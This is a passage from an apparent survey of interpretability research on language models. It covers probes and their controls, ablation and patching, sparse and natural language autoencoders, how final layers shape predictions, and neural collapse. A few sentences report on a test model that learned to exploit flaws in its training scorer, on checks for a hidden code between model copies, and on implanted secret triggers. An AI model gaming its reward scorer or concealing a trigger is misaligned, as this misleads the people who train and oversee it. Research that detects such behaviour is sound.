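| ELMo, first layer | small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
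| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. ELMo's second layer has lower probe accuracy than its first, and hardly higher than an untrained network, but it has the highest selectivity of all. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read near the input and that probes on the first layer rely on it more. A later layer can therefore have a lower probe score and still represent the property better.

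*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity on the grounds that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that real tags, unlike the control's, depend on context. Low accuracy on the control task therefore rules out one shortcut, memorising words, but the probe may still have picked up something else that correlates with the label.

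Researchers who suspect that a probe is detecting a correlate can design a control for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will succeed when the experimenter patches them in. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

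### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a property is decodable. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the representation and let the forward pass continue. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the three common tests are:

- **Ablation** removes the direction, $h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$, to see whether the output gets worse.
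- **Steering** adds more of it, $h' = h + \lambda w$, to see whether the output shifts accordingly.
- **Patching** replaces $h$ with the vector from another input, where the property is different, to see whether the output follows. It needs no probe, but it transfers everything else in the vector too.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing with patching in a 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector called CLS, which it uses to produce the final answer. Huang and Chang trained theirs to count 1 to 10 black shapes on an empty background until it made no mistakes.

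| Vector | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | count weakly decodable, patching changes the answer | count over 90% decodable, patching has no effect |
| CLS | count about 90% decodable, patching has no effect | count decodable, patching changes the answer |

In one test, Huang and Chang took an object's middle-layer vector from an image with two objects and used it to replace the same object's vector in an image containing only that object. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, so the vector must have contained information about the total, although the probe could hardly detect it. In the final layers, the probe easily read the total from the object vectors, but replacing them did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by then attention has stopped moving the count from the objects to CLS.

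Part of this result follows from the architecture. After the last layer, the network computes its answer from CLS alone, so no other vector from that layer can affect the answer. Similarly, a language model's final vector at "France" can't affect what it predicts after "is". A successful probe on such a vector may be detecting information left over from earlier computation. The experiment used a single network and very simple images. With more objects, patching moved the answer towards the other image's count, but not always all the way.

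*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models. Xun tested six Pythia models at eight points in their training. Probes were nearly perfect from the first point, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions. At the first point, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing, so the probes may have detected something in the wording of the prompts that had little to do with solving the task.

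### When ablation finds nothing

A model may hold the same information twice, as Barez and colleagues point out, so ablating one copy may leave the other intact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, ablation leaves $(0, y)$, and both a new probe and the network can still read $y$ from the second. When Jiang refitted probes after ablation in small trained networks, the probes recovered their original accuracy in every case checked.

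A more thorough test removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe works or it reaches a preset limit. Jiang applied it to small pretrained models, fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits has had an odd or even number of ones so far. Ablating one direction left most of this information in place, so it had little effect and the models appeared not to use it. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, with wide variation between runs, while removing 256 random directions eliminated less than 3%.

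Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best isn't the one where ablating its direction does the most damage. On a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the probe on Mamba-130M worked best at the last of 24 layers, where ablation lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Four layers earlier, ablation lowered it by 46 points. Single-direction ablation can't locate the computation, for the reason just given, but the mismatch is still a reason not to assume that the most readable layer is the most important one.

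Different tests of the same property can also give different results. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly. Nesting depth was decodable, but ablating its directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where the model attends, they found that the depth directions do help to set up the link between partner brackets.

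A network may also compensate for the damage an intervention does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which later components partly take over from ablated attention heads. A clear effect is therefore better evidence than no effect, and it is stronger evidence when random changes of the same size don't produce it.

### Sparse autoencoders

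A sparse autoencoder looks for structure in a representation without any labels. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest form:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

The first step turns the vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second step adds up the features in proportion to their strengths. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

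$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term makes the sum resemble the original vector, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one input. A person or another model then tries to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to analyze a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, when instructed to lie, will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement. They ranked the features at layer 20 by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly each influences the model's choice of answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

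They then subtracted features from the model's vector. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the answer on 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. When they removed smaller sets and tested on statements not used in the ranking, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the gap between the first two groups is real but perhaps narrower than 27% versus 6%. A probe may work largely by reading features that have little influence on the answer.

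The vectors rebuilt from the features had a normalised squared error of 0.21, so the features left out a good part of the originals. Hu and colleagues also note that the decomposition isn't unique. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features, and a feature with a clear meaning isn't necessarily a unit the network computes with.

### Natural language autoencoders

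Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a vector $h$ in place of one word in a prompt, and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads the description and produces a vector $\hat h$.
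3. Training rewards the verbalizer when $\hat h$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it is perfect. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each vector. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

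In most experiments, the autoencoders read a layer two-thirds of the way through Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This layer comes before the last layers, which Lombardo and colleagues measured as about the final fifth. Depth affected the descriptions of one test model, which had learned to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Descriptions from an autoencoder just before the model's midpoint mentioned these flaws, while those from one two-thirds of the way through often mentioned only the individual habits.

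Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information a vector should contain. The descriptions revealed more of that information as training went on, though the gains were sometimes small (from 83% to 86% on one classification task). The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a secret code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

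The researchers also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's vector. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house", as intended.

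In another experiment, automated agents tried to find out why the test model behaved oddly. Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause more often than agents without one, and some succeeded without seeing any training data.

Many details in the descriptions were wrong, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Others quoted lines that weren't there. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the input text. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked this way. The researchers could only confirm that such claims became more or less frequent when they changed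 how strongly the model should suspect a test.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify the vector. If the verbalizer names the *Sillok* whenever a text concerns Korean records, the reconstructor can learn to turn that name into the right vector, so the verbalizer is rewarded even when the claim is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which may not have learned the same associations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead trained a model to recover the source text from the vector, and had a separate model answer questions about the recovered text. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist and 9 more of the details than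 the best earlier method.

### What a labelled probe can't discover

Training a probe requires labelled examples. A researcher who wants to know whether a chess network represents forks must be able to recognise a fork. The probe can then show that the network represents them too, which may be surprising, but the concept isn't new to humans. Labels can also come from measurements, such as which patients later fell ill, and a probe trained on these might succeed for reasons that nobody understands. But it only provides a direction for "will fall ill", without showing what information about the patients the network used.

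*Position* (2025) argues for sparse autoencoders mainly because they can find concepts that nobody specified in advance. When the concept is already known, they often do worse than simpler methods. Each feature they find comes as a direction and a set of inputs that activate it, and a person still has to work out what those inputs have in common. If no one can, the feature may be a new concept or an artifact of the decomposition.

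A natural language autoencoder supplies the words itself, but it learned them from human text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some information in a model may be impossible to put into words. They give the example of a model that may be unable to describe a secret trigger implanted in it, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

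## What do the last layers do to a prediction?

Researchers have applied lenses and probes to every layer, and have removed layers one at a time to see what changes. The results broadly agree that earlier layers assemble candidates for the next token, and that the last layers select among them, convert the choice into coordinates that $W_U$ responds to, and adjust the model's confidence. It is less clear where this final stage begins, or whether it also contributes new reasoning.

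### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Deleting a layer means skipping it, so that $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ drop out of the sum that makes up the final vector. In a swap, the two layers run in reverse order. They did this at every layer, without retraining, and compared the predictions with those of the intact models.

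When layers were deleted or swapped, the models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy at picking the top token, and most of the damage came from changes at the two ends of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined predictions in every model, spreading the probability over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other layer barely raised the model's error. Some models therefore seem to depend on their final layer more than others do.

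In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions. The final vector is a sum, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so swapping two layers matters only if what one adds depends on what the other has just added. Neighbouring middle layers apparently work quite independently of each other. Later layers may also compensate for a missing one, but the last layer has no later layers to compensate for it.

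Lad and colleagues combined these results with earlier research and proposed that a forward pass goes through four stages. Part of their evidence is the entropy of the logit lens's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join tokens into words and names | attention goes mainly to nearby tokens |
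| Feature engineering | work out meanings from context | a probe for word senses does best here, but entropy stays high |
| Prediction ensembling | turn meanings into candidate tokens | entropy falls, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | remove what no longer helps and settle the probabilities | neurons that suppress tokens become common, and feed-forward blocks add larger vectors |

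The word-sense probe classifies whether a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Its accuracy peaks near the middle of the network, then declines at depths where the logit lens still shows no confident prediction. The boundaries between the stages are approximate, and one layer may take part in several. The stages describe averages over many tokens, so the processing of a single token may differ.

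### Three geometric phases

Lombardo and colleagues located the last layers by measuring how similar the trained lenses of neighbouring layers are. This similarity rises, plateaus and then falls, which divides the network into three phases. In the eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models they studied, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, the phases take up about 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

In the first phase, the share of positions where the trained lens ranks the model's eventual token first rises from 20% to 35%, which is high for such early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation: the top candidates in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. Guessing a common token, such as "the" or a comma, is often right.

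In the middle phase, the share of positions where the trained lens ranks the eventual token first rises to about 56%, while the logit lens's share is still only 3–10%. In the last phase, the logit lens's share rises to 30–50%, nearly catching up. Much of what these last layers do is therefore to make an existing choice readable to $W_U$. They also do some of the choosing, because the trained lens ranks the eventual token second to fifth less often than in the middle phase.

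In the last phase, layers add vectors up to ten times as long as those added earlier. In seven of the eight models, these vectors also vary along fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues call such updates "low-rank". Feed-forward blocks add more than attention blocks during this phase in both model families.

In deeper Qwen2.5 models, about 90% of the extra layers belong to the middle phase, 10% to the first and none to the last. In OLMo2, about 60% belong to the middle phase, 30% to the first and 10% to the last. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra capacity to decide between candidates.

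Their procedure places one border in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases. But the similarity curves do rise, plateau and fall as assumed, and the borders moved by only one to three layers when the researchers changed how many directions they compared. A more serious limitation is that they didn't intervene on the models, so their account of what each phase does is based on correlations.

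### From "orange" to "edly"

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows a change much closer to the output. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" close behind. Other intermediate layers gave words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thoughts". In the final layers, the top token was "edly", which completes the word.

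In another version, the model had to work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" before switching to the next token, but none of the calculation appeared in the copied text.

Gurnee and colleagues used several measurements to find the layers that carry such content:

- The lens's success at predicting the next token is almost zero in early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
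- The same word tends to stay on top at neighbouring positions in the middle layers, as one would expect of a topic or a task. In the final layers this persistence falls back towards the level of shuffled text.
- The lens's directions for different tokens have similar relationships to one another within each of three blocks of layers, and the last block is small.

Together these place the band of persistent, abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers after this band "motor" layers because their contents drive the upcoming output.

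Every lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer, so its readout had to switch to the next token at some point. The finding is that the switch comes so late and is so steep. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, and they acknowledge that this makes the borders look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual.

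They also ran a test without the lens. They gave the model an embedding that mixed two country names and tracked where the vector lay between those for the two unmixed names. In early layers its position matched the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the depth it settled close to one country or the other. This supports the band's lower border but not its upper one.

### Why 8% and 21% can both be right

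Lombardo and colleagues assign the last 21% of the depth to the final phase, while Gurnee and colleagues assign only the last 8%. The two boundaries mark different events. At 79% of the depth, the directions that carry the prediction begin to turn towards those of $W_U$. By 92%, they have turned far enough that the next token has replaced words like "orange" at the top of the lens's output. A vector can still hold plenty of abstract content partway through the first change.

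The models may also differ in depth. If the last phase is always the same number of layers, say six, it makes up 21% of a 28-layer model but 8% of a 75-layer one. Gurnee and colleagues give Claude's layers only as percentages, so readers can't tell from their paper how much of the gap depth explains.

### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed output vector $w$ to the stream, in proportion to how active it is. Multiplying $W_U$ by $w$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token. For some neurons, nearly all these effects are close to zero and a few are large. Lad and colleagues call such a neuron a prediction neuron if the large effects are mostly positive and a suppression neuron if they are mostly negative.

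Suppression can raise a token's probability without changing its logit. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 3, "Lyon" and "Marseille" have logits of 2, and there are no other tokens. "Paris" then has a probability of 58%. If a suppression neuron lowers the other two logits by 3, the probability of "Paris" rises to 96%.

In 16 models, prediction neurons became noticeable around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the depth. In roughly the last 10% of layers, their number fell and suppression neurons outnumbered them. The logit lens's predictions kept approaching the models' final predictions in these layers, sometimes faster than before. This is the main reason Lad and colleagues count residual sharpening as a separate stage.

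They also trained probes on the activity of 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on single suppression neurons did about as well as the model. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than those on any single neuron, as expected if many neurons each contribute weakly to a prediction. But a probe shows only that the neurons carry the information, and predicting an "-ing" ending is easier than the model's task of predicting the next token from the whole vocabulary.

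Lad and colleagues provide causal evidence, though only for whole layers, by making the model run each layer in a block of five twice. When the block came from the second half of the network, the final predictions had lower entropy than normal. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks, so the extra confidence seems to have gone largely to correct answers.

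### Attention heads that choose a script

The last layers can also determine the form of an answer after earlier layers have determined its content. Hindi, for example, can be written in Devanagari or Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ran the same sentences in both scripts through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other and measured how much this shifted the odds between the two scripts.

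Copying the Devanagari outputs of five heads between layers 20 and 30 into a run with Latin text made the model answer in Devanagari 36% of the time when the researchers did it only for the first token, and every time when they continued for later tokens. Random sets of heads had no such effect. The researchers found the five heads using Hindi, but the same heads also switched the script in most of the other languages they tried. They found no comparably small set that switched the output to Latin script, which seemed to result from many weak contributions.

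Lens readouts fit this order of events. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters at layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared. The model seems to have represented the word's sounds before its Devanagari spelling.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 look useless because their output vectors, though long, have little direct effect on the logits through $W_U$. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training should have shrunk these vectors unless they were useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that these neurons act through the final normalisation, and called them entropy neurons.

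The normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and then divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds length to the vector in a direction that $W_U$ maps to zero, the standard deviation increases. The logits then move closer together, so the prediction becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

We can see the effect in the earlier Paris and Rome example by giving the vectors a third coordinate that $W_U$ ignores and letting the normalisation simply rescale every vector to length 2. The final vector $(2, 0, 0)$ already has this length. If an entropy neuron adds 3.46 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 4, and rescaling gives $(1, 0, 1.73)$.

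| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 86.7% | 1 | 66.5% |
| Rome | 0 | 11.7% | 0 | 24.5% |
| the | −2 | 1.6% | −1 | 9.0% |

The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, and "Paris" stays first.

GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 dimensions, and $W_U$ maps about a dozen of them to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average and measured how much the model's error changed, first letting the divisor vary and then holding it constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

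Values in the dimensions that $W_U$ ignores can therefore still change the probabilities through the divisor. This is easy to miss when one looks only at a component's direct effect on the logits.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge against confident mistakes. Without its extra activity, the model did slightly better on tokens it already predicted correctly but much worse on some that it got confidently wrong. After "Mes", for example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", as in "mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the penalty for the mistake.

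Repetition also activates this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again. The model became very confident on the second pass, since it only had to copy the first. When they kept the neuron at its first-pass level, the entropy dropped by up to a further 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity almost back to its first-pass level, so the model appears to reduce its confidence when these heads detect repeated text.

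Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without any information from the context, a model does best to predict tokens at their overall frequencies, and these neurons move the prediction towards or away from those frequencies. One of them, in Pythia 410M, moves the prediction towards them by suppressing common tokens, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

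### Do the last layers sharpen or hedge?

The name "residual sharpening" suggests that confidence always increases towards the output, and averages over ordinary text mostly bear this out. Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, used the logit lens to measure entropy layer by layer in nine models from the GPT, Gemma and Llama families. It fell near the output in all three families. In the GPT models it declined gradually from the start, while in Gemma and Llama it first rose and then came down late. (The low values in the earliest layers may not mean much, given how unreliable the logit lens is there.)

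Entropy neurons, however, make a prediction less certain, and one experiment shows the same tendency in whole layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave models short family stories to complete. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to supply the word for her relation to Michael. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens showed most of the probability on words for relatives. In the final layers of almost all the models, that probability dipped and the entropy rose again.

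The training objective penalises overconfidence. Suppose there are two candidates, and the one the model ranks first is right 80% of the time. If the model assigns that candidate a probability of 99%, its average error is $-0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 = 0.93$. If it assigns 80%, the error is 0.50. A model that has become overconfident by the middle layers can therefore lower its error by reducing its confidence before the output, and Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers may do this. "Sharpening" is a fair description where the middle layers are undecided, but not where they are already overconfident.

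### Does the second half compute anything new?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue that most layers after the midpoint only refine the current prediction. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the vectors that each later layer added.

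Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed much of what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half worsened the prediction about as much, but later layers still added nearly the same vectors as before. The layers in the second half are thus important to the output but don't depend much on one another.

The researchers then skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and looked for effects at later ones. If the layer had computed a reusable result, such as a subtotal, attention could have carried it to later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected later positions, except for a few layers near the top. The logit lens's predictions start to converge on the final ones at around the same depth where the effect on later positions fades.

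Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer $\ell$ by its influence $e_\ell$ on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

This depth score did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in a factual question, although there were only 20 examples at each level. Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model does the same work in smaller steps. The extra layers can't be spread quite evenly, though, since Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase is hardly any longer in larger Qwen2.5 models.

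According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), models that write out long chains of reasoning don't seem to use their layers in a fundamentally different way within a forward pass either. They may be better at hard problems mainly because they run more forward passes, each of which can use the text produced by earlier ones.

This result doesn't obviously fit with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who found abstract content up to 92% of the way through Claude's layers. Later token positions may read such content from earlier layers, and the copies in higher layers may serve only the current token. The two groups also studied different models with different tests, and neither result rules out the other.

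The evidence on difficulty is mixed too. Curth and colleagues varied difficulty by making their family stories 2 to 10 steps long, and they restricted the answer to one token so the models had to do all the work in one forward pass. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to emerge a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did the task badly. The difference was clearer in models that the researchers had trained specifically on these stories.

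Csordás and colleagues also found that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers in small models they trained from scratch on maths. The effect was stronger when the models weren't trained to predict the questions, which are largely unpredictable. Ordinary language models do train on unpredictable text, so they may use their upper layers to match probabilities because this reduces their error.

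### Evidence against pure formatting

One way to test whether the last layers do more than tidy up a finished answer is to remove one and measure the harm to the model's reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends heavily on how the harm is measured. The study removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same multiple-choice questions in different ways. When the test compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops in performance. Studies that score only probabilities can therefore make late layers look more dispensable than they are.

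The drops were especially large on GSM8K. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. When Song and colleagues disabled the 32 attention heads in layer 35 one at a time, accuracy fell by about 60 points for each of a few heads and barely changed for most of the others. This is the strongest evidence against a pure formatting account, because attention heads bring in information from other positions, so a layer that depends on them does more than convert the vector it receives.

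Removing part of the last layer can ruin a written answer even if that layer does no reasoning, because written answers are sensitive to any kind of damage. If the removal spoils 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution has an 87% chance of containing at least one spoiled token, and a single wrong digit can ruin the result. The critical heads might only copy the right number from an earlier line, which would count as selecting an output. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to check whether the damaged model still sets up the right steps and fails only at writing them down.

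The pattern also differs between models. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. On GSM8K, both depended most on their early and middle layers, and the deeper layers mainly stabilised the result. The extreme dependence on a few heads in the last layer may be peculiar to Qwen3-8B.

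## How much do the last layers keep besides the coming output?

People often describe late layers as holding only "task-relevant" patterns, rather than the "generic" patterns of earlier layers. Whether that is true depends on what it means for a layer to hold something.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, and its last-layer vector has only two numbers. The first is 10 for a landbird and −10 for a waterbird. The second is 0.1 for a land background and −0.1 for a water background. All four combinations of bird and background are equally common.

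The bird's type accounts for 99.99% of the variance in these vectors. The background accounts for the remaining 0.01%, but a linear probe can still read it without error from the sign of the second number. The two numbers also determine whether the bird matches its background, but this depends on whether their signs agree, and no linear probe can get more than three of the four sign combinations right.

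The answer accounts for almost all of the variance in this layer, but the background and the match can also be recovered from it. Much of the apparent conflict in the research arises because some studies measure variance and others measure what can be recovered.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

The best evidence that last layers discard everything else comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks labelled practically every training image correctly. The error $-\log p$ is still above zero at that point, so training keeps adjusting the weights. During this phase, the vectors that enter the final linear layer approached a simple arrangement, which the researchers named neural collapse:

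1. The vectors of all training images in a class move towards the class average, so the variation within each class shrinks towards zero.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and spread out evenly, as far apart as they can get.
3. The final layer's row of weights for each class lines up with that class's average.
4. The network's choice becomes simply the class with the nearest average.

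The angle between class averages follows from a short calculation. Let $v_1,\dots,v_C$ be the $C$ class averages after subtracting the overall average and scaling each to length 1. They add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_c v_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

With two classes, the averages point in opposite directions, and with three they are 120° apart. With ten, the cosine between any two averages is −1/9, an angle of about 96°, and the averages occupy nine dimensions. If the collapse were complete, a photo of a cat on a sofa and one of a cat on grass would have the same vector. That vector would encode only which of the ten classes the network had assigned, at most 3.3 bits of information.

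Once the network labels every training example correctly, it can reduce its training loss only by becoming more confident. Evenly spread class averages give the most confidence for a given vector length. According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), theorists have proved that this arrangement is optimal for standard supervised training objectives.

Real networks only approach this limit. Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking variation on training images, from datasets with the same number of examples of each class. A probe may still be able to read very small variation, like the 0.1 in the bird example, because it can multiply that variation by a large weight. Neural collapse therefore supports the "task-relevant" description if the description is about variance, but it doesn't establish what a probe could find.

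### Why language models collapse only partly

A language model also ends in a linear classifier, with tokens as its classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) explains why it still can't collapse the way an image classifier does.

One obstacle is the number of dimensions. Ten classes need nine dimensions to form the even arrangement, so GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need 50,256, but the vectors of the largest GPT-2 have 1,600. Some tokens are also far more common than others. And most language models pass through their training data only a few times, so they never reach the phase in which collapse happens.

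The uncertainty of language is a more basic obstacle. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, more than half of which begin with "Once upon a time". A comma follows in about three-quarters of these cases. The model's vector after "time" is the same in all of them, so it can't match both the average vector for the comma and the average for some other token. The model's best prediction is a probability of about 75% for the comma. In another text, the comma may be almost certain. The vectors in the two places have to differ because the probabilities do, even when the correct token is the same. A model that fully collapsed its vectors for the comma would lose this difference and make worse predictions.

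Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on the stories, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and vectors of 64 to 1,024 numbers. In larger models and after longer training, vectors with the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between clusters, and the cluster averages spread more evenly. But the averages did not become more aligned with the corresponding rows of $W_U$. These models had at most 205 million parameters, so larger ones may collapse further, but uncertainty about the next token limits collapse in models of any size.

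### Features that a classifier neglects

Networks often rely on shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted birds onto photographs of land or water so that 95% of the training images have a matching background. A network trained on these images does badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. It may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may recognise them but give that information too little weight.

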